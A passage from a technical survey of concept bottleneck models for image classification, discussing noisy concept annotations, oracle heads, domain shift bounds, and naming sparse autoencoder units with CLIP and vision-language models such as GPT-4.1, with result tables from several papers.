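Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to identify objects in images that contained several of them. They then froze it and gave it a new task, classifying images of a single object by shape, color and texture. There are 36 classes, so random guessing is right 2.8% of the time.

They learned post-hoc concept vectors from four sets of correctly labeled images:

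- the single-object images of the task itself;
- images of several objects that all have the concept;
- images of several objects of which at least one has it;
- abstract patterns that share the concept but look quite different.

The other four versions learned from images of the task itself but with imperfect labels. Three used labels from one model each: CLIP, DINOv3 (which can also match images to text) and the object detector Grounding DINO. The fourth used the true labels with a random 25% of them flipped.

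Each concept layer then fed an ordinary linear head, trained on the class labels, and an oracle head, which applies the correct rule from true concepts to classes and learns nothing from the scores. Suppose a layer has features for three colors, but the names "red" and "green" are swapped. The trained head learns that a high "green" score means a red object, and loses no accuracy. The oracle head classifies every red object as green and every green object as red, so it is right only about blue ones.

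| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy, % | Trained head, % | Oracle head, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels flipped | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
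| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

Concept accuracy here is the share of correct yes-or-no answers on the task's own images. The trained heads have nearly identical accuracy, as expected from the results on random features, while the oracle heads differ by 96 points. A developer could easily miss the problem. The concept vectors learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on held-out patterns and supported a perfect classifier, but the oracle head was only 21% accurate with them.

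A leakage measure would not have revealed this either. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed one for the trained heads, and it was highest (0.56) for the concepts learned from task images and lowest (0.41) for those learned from abstract patterns.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) in effect ran the reverse test, keeping the trained head and replacing the concept scores with their true values. Their images show two types of fictional robot that differ in body parts such as feet and knees. A label-free bottleneck trained on CLIP's labels was 71.9% accurate, but correcting all its uncertain concepts lowered this to 53.6%. Correction raised the accuracy of a standard bottleneck, trained on true labels for the relevant concepts, from 84.5% to 92.0%.

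The label-free model's drop in accuracy has more than one possible cause, however. When Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the scores with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no, accuracy fell by a similar amount. As in Park's test on CIFAR-10, the head had evidently relied on exact score values that any correction erases. The oracle head avoids this problem because it leaves the scores unchanged, but it requires a task where someone knows the correct rule, which is rare outside synthetic data.

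### Accurate answers and useless scores

The most puzzling result in the table is Grounding DINO's, with 85% concept accuracy but only 4% oracle accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector struggled to find these concepts, and they attribute this to its training on natural photographs. The rest of the explanation is an inference from the numbers. Every object has exactly one shape, one color and one texture. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of these, there must be at least ten concepts (for example, four shapes, three colors and three textures), of which only three apply to any object. A layer that outputs "no" for every concept would then be right at least 70% of the time without identifying anything. With ten concepts, 85% accuracy still leaves an average of 1.5 errors per object, and the oracle needs all three attributes to be right.

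Even this doesn't fully explain the 4%. Grounding DINO labeled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. A model given only these two labels, guessing among the classes that fit them, would get 4 of the 36 classes right on average, or 11%. The scores for the other concepts must therefore have shifted the oracle's predictions toward wrong classes, possibly because the scores have different scales and one large, wrong score outweighs several correct ones.

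The vectors learned from images in which all objects share the concept show the opposite pattern. Their yes-or-no answers are only 70% correct, but the oracle head gets 99%. This could happen if one red object produces a lower "red" score than the several red objects in the training images did. The score would then fall below the cutoff for "yes" but stay above the scores for green and blue, so the oracle would still choose the right color. The same effect may explain why DINOv3's labels give 58% concept accuracy but 78% with the oracle.

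Of the two results, the oracle's is more relevant to sparse heads. A sparse head applies no cutoff, so whether scores rank images correctly matters more than whether they fall on the right side of a fixed value.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each learned concept vector and a vector trained on the true labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.96 for the concepts learned from task images and 0.47 for abstract patterns. It was only 0.02 for the labels with 25% random flips, although those concepts were 98% accurate, and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the three models' labels. In this half of the experiment, the measure therefore can't separate good concepts from bad ones.

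A likely reason is redundancy among the activations. If two activations are always equal, a vector that uses only one of them gives the same scores as a vector that uses only the other, even though the two vectors are perpendicular. The layers trained on imperfect labels also came from a different procedure than the post-hoc vectors, so they may have learned different but equivalent directions. Low similarity is therefore only weak evidence that two vectors measure different things, although high similarity is good evidence that they measure the same thing.

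### Random and systematic annotation errors

The layer trained on randomly flipped labels did almost as well as the one trained on perfect labels, even though its labels contained more errors than many automatic annotators make. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this by comparing the actual training with the intended training.

Let $c_k$ be the true value of concept $k$ on an image, $\tilde c_k$ the annotator's value and $\hat c_k$ the concept layer's prediction. For a linear layer with a standard loss, the gradient for the weight on activation $f_j$ is proportional to the prediction error times the activation. Training on the annotator's labels stops when this product averages to zero:

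$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_k - \tilde c_k)\, f_j\big] = 0$$

At the same weights, the gradient for the true labels is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_k - c_k)\, f_j\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat c_k - \tilde c_k)\, f_j\big]}_{=\,0} + \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c_k - c_k)\, f_j\big]$$

Only the last term remains, which is the average product of the annotation error and the activation. If it is zero for every activation, training on the true labels would not change the weights, and because the loss is convex, no other weights would give a lower loss on the true labels. So the annotated labels can contain errors, as long as those errors are unrelated to anything the network detects.

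Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of an annotator that reports a boat in every image that shows water. Suppose that 40 of 100 photographs show water and 20 of those also show a boat. The annotation error is 1 on the 20 photographs that show water but no boat, and 0 on the rest. If the network has an activation that is 1 for water and 0 otherwise, the product of error and activation averages 0.2. The average would still be 0.2 with a million photographs of the same kind, because the errors all have the same sign and don't cancel. The concept layer therefore learns to detect water instead of boats, and more data reinforces this mistake.

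Suppose instead that the annotator tosses a coin for each photograph to decide whether its boat score will be too high or too low, always by the same amount. On the photographs with water, the positive and negative errors tend to cancel, so the average product approaches zero as the number of photographs grows.

Randomly flipped yes-or-no labels are slightly different because their errors depend on whether the photograph has a boat. A flip can only lower the label if there is a boat and only raise it if there isn't. If 25% of the labels are flipped, the average label is 0.75 for photographs with boats and 0.25 for the others. A layer trained on enough of these photographs learns scores near those averages instead of 1 and 0. The gap is half as wide, but photographs with boats still score higher, and a cutoff of 0.5 still works. A zero average product is therefore sufficient for an accurate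 concept, but not necessary.

"Enough of them" is an important condition. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) flipped the labels of a standard bottleneck for the bird photographs in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Training adjusts the whole network in this kind of bottleneck.

| Labels flipped, % | Concept accuracy, % | Class accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5 | 74.3 |
| 20 | 91.6 | 50.4 |
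| 40 | 85.4 | 4.0 |

With 40% flips, the model did as poorly as Grounding DINO's oracle head and had nearly the same concept accuracy. The damage was concentrated in about a quarter of the concepts, which were 39.6% accurate, while the others stayed at 98.6%. Even when Park and colleagues replaced every concept score with its true value, class accuracy reached only 53.1%, so the noise had also damaged the head's weights.

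Label noise probably affects rare concepts most. If 5% of 5,000 training photographs show a concept, flipping 40% of the labels leaves 150 correct "yes" labels and 1,900 false ones. The errors would cancel with unlimited data, but with limited data a large network can fit many of them. Elements was an easier case because its images were simple and the frozen network already distinguished the objects.

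Systematic errors can also do more harm than random ones when a user corrects a model. In the robot task, a simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's errors were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model's were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement from perfect corrections, and the language model's only 11%.

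### Measuring how systematic the errors are

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared annotators by measuring how strongly each concept's annotation errors correlated with each of the network's activations. On Elements, the average strength was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO is the best of the three by this criterion, but the ranking under the oracle head is the reverse.

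The correlations differ very little, and correlation leaves out two things that affect the gradient. It ignores the size of the errors, so an annotator with small systematic errors can score worse than one that is completely wrong. It also subtracts the average error, which hides a tendency to miss a concept everywhere. Schmalwasser and colleagues say that errors must be both large and correlated to cause harm, but ranking annotators by correlation alone ignores whether the errors are large.

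An annotator that never reports stripes has an error of −1 on every striped object and 0 elsewhere, so its error correlates with an activation exactly as strongly as stripes do. If the network represents stripes through many activations that each respond only a little, all these correlations will be low, and the annotator's total failure will look like mild noise. The results for flipped labels suggest that the network may represent concepts this way. Flipped labels should produce errors that correlate negatively with any activation that tracks the concept, but Schmalwasser and colleagues found no more significant correlations than chance would produce.

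### Estimating the shift without concept labels

The poor results with abstract patterns have a different cause, since the labels were correct but the images were unlike those of the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues limit the resulting error with a standard bound from domain adaptation, the study of how models perform on data that differ from their training data:

$$\text{error}_{\text{task}}(\pi) \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{aux}}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda$$

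Here $\pi$ is the learned concept detector, "aux" stands for the auxiliary images it learned from, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single detector can achieve on both kinds of images. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of detectors, between how often the pair disagrees on one kind of image and how often it disagrees on the other.

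First, $\pi$ can be wrong on the task's images only where the best shared detector is also wrong or where the two disagree. Second, their rate of disagreement on the auxiliary images is at most the sum of their error rates there. Third, the divergence limits how much more often they can disagree on the task's images than on the auxiliary images. If the concept means the same thing in both sets of images and one detector can handle both, $\lambda$ is small and the shift between the sets is the main concern.

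Estimating the divergence doesn't require any concept labels for the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from the activations whether an image came from the auxiliary set or the task. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimate is

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The divergence ranges from 0, when the classifier can do no better than guessing ($\epsilon = 0.5$), to 2, when it is always right. On Elements, the researchers used each of the four image sets in turn as the auxiliary set and as the task. The correlation between the estimated divergence and the actual loss of concept accuracy was more than 0.9.

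This makes the estimate useful for choosing between auxiliary datasets, but the bound is often too loose to guarantee anything. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, the bound allows 80 percentage points of additional error, while random guessing is wrong only 50% of the time. The classifier also responds to any difference between the images, including differences that don't matter for the concept.

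The researchers repeated the test with the bird photographs and Broden's annotated images, and found a correlation above 0.85. This is weaker support than it seems, because two datasets allow only four combinations, two of which pair a dataset with itself. The argument also assumes that a concept's meaning stays the same across datasets, but the researchers matched "upperparts" in the bird data to "body" in Broden, which is a different concept.

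They also took the images with a concept from the auxiliary dataset and the images without it from the task dataset. A detector for "beak" could therefore succeed in training by distinguishing Broden images from bird photographs, without detecting beaks. Such a detector would certainly fail later, and the two datasets would also be easy to tell apart, so this design favors a high correlation. This is a clear case of the problem Nicolson and colleagues describe, in which the choice of images without a concept changes what the concept's vector means.

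### Comparisons with human annotations

Elements is an unfair test for models trained on photographs because its images are geometric shapes on white backgrounds. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore also compared the three annotators with human labels for 50 of the bird attributes. All three annotators' errors correlated significantly with the network's activations, while errors from randomly flipping labels did not. This shows that systematic errors are not limited to synthetic images, though the correlation measure has the same limits here.

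Debole and colleagues measured concept quality more directly on Shapes3D (computer-generated objects), CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and the bird photographs. They gave every model the same concepts that the human annotators or the image generator had used, so each learned feature had a known correct answer. The quality of the automatic annotations depended heavily on the dataset. The best annotator for Shapes3D was CLIP, with precision and recall of only 0.32 and 0.30. For CelebA it was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with 0.69 and 0.67. For the birds it was Grounding DINO, with 0.97 and 0.90.

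Grounding DINO was poor on both synthetic datasets and excellent on birds. Its precision on birds is much higher than the roughly 0.72 that Srivastava and colleagues found, possibly because Debole and colleagues' pipeline searches each image only for the phrases listed for its class. If they drew up those lists from the human labels for each species, the lists would have ruled out most false detections.

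The next table compares class predictions, scored by F1 (which combines precision and recall), with the learned concepts, scored by the area under the curve (AUC).

| Concept labels | Shapes3D, class F1 | Concept AUC | Faces, class F1 | Concept AUC | Birds, class F1 | Concept AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or human | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
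| CLIP (label-free bottleneck) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

On birds, the label-free bottleneck predicts species almost as well as the model with human labels (0.68 against 0.69), although its concepts score 0.25 against 0.91. On faces, where the task is to predict gender, the label-free bottleneck predicts better than the human-labeled model, although its concepts are much worse. These results repeat the pattern from Elements on photographs with human annotations. VLG-CBM on birds is the only case where a model's annotations produced fairly good concepts, and it predicts species less well than the label-free bottleneck.

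Debole and colleagues describe the concept values as areas under the ROC curve, for which a meaningless feature would get 0.5, but most of the automatic values are lower and the paper doesn't explain why. On that reading, 0.25 would mean that the features are usually higher when the concept is absent, and reversing their signs would raise the score to 0.75. The numbers would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, though this is only a guess. A meaningless feature would then score about the fraction of images that have the concept, which averages 12% on Shapes3D because 5 of the 42 concepts apply to each image. Either reading puts these features far below the ones trained on human labels. The label-free bottleneck also ran without its usual filters, which might have removed some of the worst concepts.

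Debole and colleagues also measured leakage. They trained one classifier on the learned scores and another on the true concepts, starting with the concept least related to the class and adding the others one at a time. Their leakage score averages the amounts by which the first classifier outperforms the second. For the label-free bottleneck on birds it was 0.01, close to the minimum, but the features may still contain information that their names don't describe. Because of the majority vote, the true concepts almost determine the species, and Park and colleagues' model reached 99.8% when they supplied all of them. Learned features can hardly do better than that, however much unintended information they carry.

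The human annotations are also imperfect. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks and found that 72 used the bird photographs. They list noisy, missing and subjective annotations among that dataset's problems. When a "buff wing" feature disagrees with a bird's annotation, either one may be wrong.

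## Heads on sparse autoencoder features in image models

A list of concepts written in advance may include some that the network never learned to detect. A developer can avoid this problem by using a sparse autoencoder to break the network's activations down into units that recur across images, and only then looking for words to describe the units. The developer finally fits a sparse head on these units.

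### How a sparse autoencoder splits up activations

A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input using only a few active units. Its input is the backbone's activation vector $a$ for one image, which has $n$ numbers. An encoder turns this vector into values $h$ for $m$ units, and a decoder turns those values back into an approximation $\hat a$. De Santis and colleagues use the standard form:

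$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat a = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

$W_E$ and $W_D$ are learned weights, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $j$ of $W_D$ is the dictionary vector $d_j$ of unit $j$, so the reconstruction is a sum, $\hat a = b_D + \sum_j h_j d_j$. Training minimizes the average over all images of

$$\lVert a - \hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

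The first term is the reconstruction error. The second pushes unit values to exactly zero, as the same penalty does to weights in the elastic net. The autoencoder's sparsity limits how many units are active on one image, which is separate from the head's limit on how many units have a weight for one class.

The dictionary usually has more units than the layer has neurons, to allow for superposition. Suppose that a layer with two neurons represents three concepts as arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Because unit values can't be negative, a dictionary with only two of these arrows can't reproduce the third. A dictionary with all three needs only one active unit for an image that contains one of the concepts. If all three concepts are present at equal strength, the arrows sum to zero, so this arrangement works only when few concepts occur together.

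Developers choose different dictionary sizes. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used 8,192 units for 1,024 activations. De Santis and colleagues used four times as many units as activations for ImageNet, equal numbers for the bird photographs, and a quarter as many for the skin lesion images. On ImageNet, an average of 39 of their 8,192 units were active per image.

Some units end up dead, meaning that they are zero on every training image. A dead unit adds nothing to the reconstruction and gets almost no signal from training that could revive it. Others are nearly dead and fire on a handful of images. De Santis and colleagues remove both kinds before naming anything. To decide how many units they can afford to lose, they feed the reconstruction $\hat a$ to the original classifier in place of $a$ and compute the recovered share of its performance,

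$$1 - \frac{L(\hat a) - L(a)}{L(0) - L(a)}$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. The value is 1 if the reconstruction works as well as the real activations and 0 if it works no better than a vector of zeros. They drop the rarest units as long as this share falls by no more than about one percentage point. On ImageNet it went from 97.74% to 97.63%.

These checks show that the units preserve the information the classifier needs, but the loss does not reward units that a person can understand. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this. De Santis and colleagues inspected random units by hand because good values on all their other measures could not guarantee that the units were interpretable.

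### Naming a unit after the nearest word

Rao and colleagues put the head directly on the autoencoder's units. They trained the autoencoder on CLIP's activations for CC3M, a collection of about three million web images, and reused the same units for every classification task. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, they could compare each dictionary vector with the vector of every word $v$ in a vocabulary $\mathcal V$ of the 20,000 most common English words. Unit $j$ gets the name

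$$s_j = \arg\max_{v\in\mathcal V} \; \cos\big(d_j,\, T(v)\big)$$

where $T$ is CLIP's text encoder.

This rule always returns a word, because one of the 20,000 similarities has to be the highest. If a unit's best matches are "magnesium" at 0.12 and "weather" at 0.11, it is named "magnesium", and readers see the same kind of label as for a unit that closely matches "yellow". Rao and colleagues' user study instructions include a unit with no consistent meaning, which is named "specified" although its images have nothing obvious in common.

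Such names appear in explanations. When De Santis and colleagues fit this design to skin lesion images, the model correctly classified a melanoma with "magnesium" and "ted" as the largest contributions. Its confidence was 17%, barely above the 14% expected from a random choice among seven classes. When a model of this design mistook a great grey shrike for a flycatcher, the five largest contributions were "colors", "kramer", "field", "beige" and "flea".

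The vocabulary also limits how specific a name can be. Rao and colleagues found two units both named "bridge". After they added longer phrases to the list, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When they instead removed "bridge", the names changed to "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for those two types of bridge. A user who saw "lisbon" in an explanation might conclude that the model recognizes the city.

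The name may also be wrong because it describes the dictionary vector, which the unit adds to the reconstruction, while the head uses the unit's value, which depends on the encoder. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron shows that what a unit adds can be a poor guide to what activates it, so a name from the decoder still needs checking against images.

### How well the nearest words fit

Rao and colleagues tested the labels in a small user study. They ranked the units by how closely each unit's dictionary vector matched its assigned word, then drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000. For each unit, 22 respondents saw twelve highly activating images, four from each of three datasets, and rated whether the images shared a recognizable concept and whether the word described it. For comparison, the respondents also rated nine of CLIP's own neurons,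 which CLIP-Dissect had named.

The autoencoder units were more consistent than the neurons, and their names were more accurate. Consistency fell as the similarity between vector and word fell, and it was poor in the group with the lowest similarity. That group represents about a quarter of the dictionary, so many units may have no meaning that a word could capture. A simple improvement would be to leave a unit unnamed when its best similarity is low. The study has the same weakness as other ratings based on top images, and 15 units are too few to estimate how many of the 8,192 names are right.

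A comparison with human annotations was less favorable. The SUN Attributes dataset records which of 102 attributes apply to each photograph of a scene. Rao and colleagues used the attributes as the vocabulary, discarded units that matched no attribute well, and merged units with the same name. They used the Jaccard index to measure agreement between the model and the annotators, which is the number of attributes both marked divided by the number either marked. If annotators mark six attributes and the model marks five, with two in common, the index is 2/9, or 22%.

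The named units scored 18.3%. Comparing each image with the attribute's text in CLIP, without the autoencoder, scored 22.0%. A user who wants a score for a particular attribute would therefore do slightly better with CLIP alone. However, the autoencoder was not trained on this dataset and may have no unit for some of the attributes.

The most informative test used a version of Waterbirds in which every landbird in the training images appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a model can classify the birds by their surroundings. Rao and colleagues trained a head with five units per class: "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic" for landbirds, and "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing" for waterbirds. They sorted the units by name into birds and everything else, then removed one group or the other.

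| Units kept | All test images, % | Landbirds on water, % | Waterbirds on land, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 |
| Bird names only | 89.4 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Other names only | 60.8 | 28.5 | 28.8 |

If the names were arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect keeping "gull" and deleting "beach" to help. The improvement therefore supports the names as a group, but it doesn't confirm any single name, and nobody can say what "clic" detects. The bird units also seem to respond partly to the background. With only those units, the model recognized 91.4% of waterbirds on water but 71.3% on land, so "gull" or "ducks" may be partly detecting water.

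### Training a new feature to match the name

De Santis and colleagues treat an autoencoder unit's name as a hypothesis about the unit. Because such hypotheses are hard to confirm, in their M-CBM they use the units only to find candidate concepts, then train new features for the head on annotations of those concepts.

To name a unit, the researchers show OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't. Half of the inactive images are random and half are the ones most similar to the active images, which should help the model tell, for example, whether a unit detects a red head or a red bird. The prompt forbids class names, which prevents circular explanations, but even a unit that does detect herons must then get a name like "long-legged gray bird". The researchers merge units with nearly identical names.

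GPT-4.1 then annotates about 1,000 images per concept. Up to 500 come from the images that activate the unit most, and an equal number are images that don't activate it, again split between random and similar images. GPT-4.1 is given 25 images at a time, with the concept's name and a reference grid of the unit's 25 most active images, and marks whether the concept is present in each. A new linear layer is trained to predict these annotations from the backbone's activations, using only the annotated image-concept pairs. GLM-SAGA then fits the sparse head.

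The benefit is that a wrong name may become accurate. Suppose a unit responds to water, but GPT-4.1 names it "long legs" because its top images all show herons. In Discover-then-Name, the head would use the water detector under the wrong name. In M-CBM, the annotations record long legs, so training pushes the new feature toward detecting legs. The layer may still learn to use water, because half the annotated images are ones that activate the water unit, so legs and water tend to occur together in the training data.

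The drawback is that the feature is no longer part of the backbone. If the original network relied on water, a successful M-CBM would replace the water unit with an accurate leg detector, and its explanations would not show that reliance. They describe the new model and are only indirect evidence about the original network. The new features are also not sparse like the autoencoder's. Most autoencoder units are zero on most images, but the new concept scores are almost never exactly zero, so terms like "NOT scattered light brown pigmentation" reappear in the explanations.

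For the skin lesion images, some of the minor concepts for "Melanocytic nevus" (a common mole) referred to skin tone. De Santis and colleagues think that the highlighting slightly changed how the skin around the mole looked, and that GPT-4.1 over-interpreted the change. In Discover-then-Name, a mistake like this would produce only a wrong label. In M-CBM, however, GPT-4.1 then annotates skin tone and the layer learns to predict it, so the finished model may use skin tone even if the original network did not.

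### How reliable the annotations are

The value of retraining depends on how accurate GPT-4.1's answers are. De Santis and colleagues compared them with the human labels for 293 of the bird attributes, using 25 images for each. The answers matched the human labels 65.91% of the time when GPT-4.1 was given only the attribute's name and 69.46% when it was also given a reference grid. Giving it one image at a time raised this to 74.00%. The human labels are noisy, which limits the possible agreement, and plain accuracy is a poor measure for rare attributes.

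The reference grid might also mislead GPT-4.1. If a unit responds to both red heads and autumn leaves, its top images include both, and GPT-4.1 could start labeling leaves as "red head". To test this, the researchers replaced five of the 25 reference images with images of an unrelated attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked the main attribute as present in 23.2% of images showing the unrelated one, compared with 19.8% of other images that lacked the main attribute. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so GPT-4.1 seems to rely mainly on the words. But with only 293 contaminated test images, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

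Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and annotation about $0.14, or roughly $45 in total for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. Annotating ImageNet one image at a time would raise the annotation cost from $370 to $9,250.

### Accuracy and concept prediction

The next table shows accuracy at NCC = 5, meaning that five concepts, on average, account for 95% of the absolute contributions to a class score. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy of each class, which matters for the skin lesions because some classes are much more common than others. "VLG-CBM, repaired" is the version that searches every image for every concept.

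| Model | Birds (CUB), % | Skin lesions (ISIC2018), % | Skin lesions, balanced, % | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 75.37 | 76.15 |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 70.14 | 72.18 |
| VLG-CBM, repaired | 69.12 | 64.55 | 64.63 | not run |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.08 | 61.44 | 64.29 | 62.20 |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.12 | 43.92 | 42.47 | 60.23 |
| Discover-then-Name, CLIP ResNet-50 | 38.21 | 35.38 | 39.85 | 46.71 |

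Discover-then-Name does much worse here than in its own paper, where the ResNet-50 version reached 72.9% on ImageNet, close to the 73.3% of a dense head on CLIP's features. Rao and colleagues chose their heads for accuracy and didn't limit them to five concepts. Their dictionary is also poorly suited to birds and skin lesions. They say that the web images produced no highly fine-grained concepts, such as the body parts of birds.

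M-CBM also has the advantage of a backbone trained on each task, while Discover-then-Name requires CLIP. Random features did far better on task-trained backbones than on CLIP in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments, so part of the gap probably doesn't come from the concepts. M-CBM also leads the label-free bottleneck and VLG-CBM by 5 to 16 points, and all three used the same backbones. But M-CBM and VLG-CBM differ in the source of their concepts and in their annotator, so the results don't show how much of that lead comes from the autoencoder.

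De Santis and colleagues also measured how well each concept layer predicts its own annotations on test images, using the area under the ROC curve. They repeated the M-CBM pipeline with InternVL3.5, which anyone can download, in place of GPT-4.1.

| Concept prediction, area under the curve, % | Birds, all | Worst tenth | Skin lesions, all | Worst tenth | ImageNet, all | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
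| VLG-CBM, repaired | 62.0 | 45.6 | 73.4 | 52.9 | not run | not run |
| M-CBM with GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 78.4 |
| M-CBM with InternVL3.5 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 74.4 | 56.5 | 71.0 | 59.3 |

M-CBM's worst concepts on birds are easier to predict than VLG-CBM's average concept. De Santis and colleagues caution that the model's own annotator supplied the labels being predicted, so a high score shows only that the annotations are consistent and learnable. M-CBM may also benefit from the choice of images, because its annotated images come mostly from the two extremes, where the autoencoder unit is either highly active or inactive, and the hard cases may lie in between.

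With InternVL3.5, ImageNet accuracy at NCC = 5 fell from 72.18% to 56.76%. Bird accuracy fell only from 73.70% to 71.40%, even though concept prediction was almost 16 points worse. Averaged over six levels of NCC from 5 to 30, bird accuracy barely changed (74.18% to 74.02%). De Santis and colleagues suspect leakage, since separating 200 bird classes may take much less information than separating 1,000 varied classes.

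### Fewer concepts for each image

NEC and NCC count the concepts behind one class score, but a prediction depends on all the scores. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) counts every concept that affects at least one class on a given image. For the label-free bottleneck on ImageNet, the average was 4,238 of 4,521 concepts, even though its head is sparse for each class. A full account of why "tiger" scored higher than the other 999 classes therefore involves nearly every concept, though explaining why it scored higher than "leopard" requires only the weights of those two classes.

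Schrodi and colleagues reduce this number by filtering the concepts before they reach the head. They find the concepts with non-negative matrix factorization. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method describes activations as sums of shared vectors, but it uses different constraints. A concept's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's activations. For each image, the model subtracts a learned offset from every score, keeps the $k$ highest results and sets the rest to zero.

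| Dataset | Concepts available | Active per image | Accuracy, % | Without the filter, % | Original network, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3,000 | 42 | 79.32 | 79.80 | 80.9 |
| Birds (CUB) | 200 | 64 | 74.96 | 75.15 | 76.7 |
| Places365 | 1,825 | 162 | 51.20 | 52.41 | 53.69 |

On ImageNet, the filter removes almost 99% of the concepts and lowers accuracy by half a point. Accuracy fell quickly as $k$ decreased with random concept vectors, but not with the discovered concepts. This agrees with the results for small NEC.

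The concepts have no names. As in Wong and colleagues' original study, users interpret each concept by looking at image crops that activate it strongly. The researchers looked at nine crops for each of 100 random ImageNet concepts and judged that 12 of the concepts mixed unrelated things. They also edited some photographs to test whether concepts respond to what the crops show. Removing a saw blade from one image lowered the score of the saw-blade concept from about 0.5 to 0.25. Such edits give stronger evidence than crops alone because they test whether changing the supposed cause changes the effect, but the paper shows only a few examples.

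Schrodi and colleagues tried to name concepts with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images. Many of the descriptions were good, but many were poor, especially for concepts that were abstract or not centered on an object. They had to review the descriptions and correct or rewrite the poor ones, which is impractical for thousands of concepts.

### Selecting a small set before naming

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, make careful naming affordable by first reducing the number of units. They start with an autoencoder of 8,192 units and a "teacher", a small nonlinear classifier trained on the same backbone. They then add units to a linear "student" one at a time. In each round, they take the images on which the student's output differs most from the teacher's and find the regions that influence the teacher but not the student. The units active in those regions become candidates,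 and the winner is the one with the highest score

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R\rVert_2}{\lVert c_j\rVert_2}$$

Here $c_j$ lists unit $j$'s activations on all images, and $R$ is the part of the teacher's output that the selected units can't yet reproduce. A unit scores highly if it is active on images where the student makes the same kind of error.

After selection, Stammer and colleagues retrain the head with nested dropout. At each training step, they pick a random number $l$ and set every unit after the first $l$ to zero. The head learns to work with any number of units taken in order, and it can stop adding them once its confidence passes a threshold. It reached 90% confidence with two units on one photograph of a gorilla, but needed 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

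| Dataset | Classes | Units selected | Balanced accuracy compared with teacher, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (varied objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

These numbers cover the whole vocabulary, so a small one doesn't guarantee a short sum for each class. Classifying the skin lesions takes by far the most units, even though they have the fewest classes. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to a difficult, unbalanced dataset and a weak teacher. The autoencoder had also learned its units from web images. Before the researchers adapted the autoencoder to the lesions, the student was 12.4 points less accurate than the teacher.

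Stammer and colleagues had only a few dozen units to name, so they could use MAIA, which would be too expensive to run on the full dictionary. MAIA is an automated agent that tests its guesses about a unit by running experiments, such as editing an image to see whether the unit responds to color or shape. It still makes mistakes. It named one unit "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but some of the images that activate the unit seem to show the handle and trigger of a chainsaw. A user can more easily spot such an error among 34 names than among 8,192. Stammer and colleagues recommend human review and leave a systematic check of MAIA's names to future work.

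They also warn that the selection rewards agreement with the teacher, not correctness. If the teacher recognizes tench by the hands of the person holding the fish, the method should select a unit for hands. This helps a developer who wants to find the shortcut, but only if the unit is named "hands".

### Tests of the units themselves

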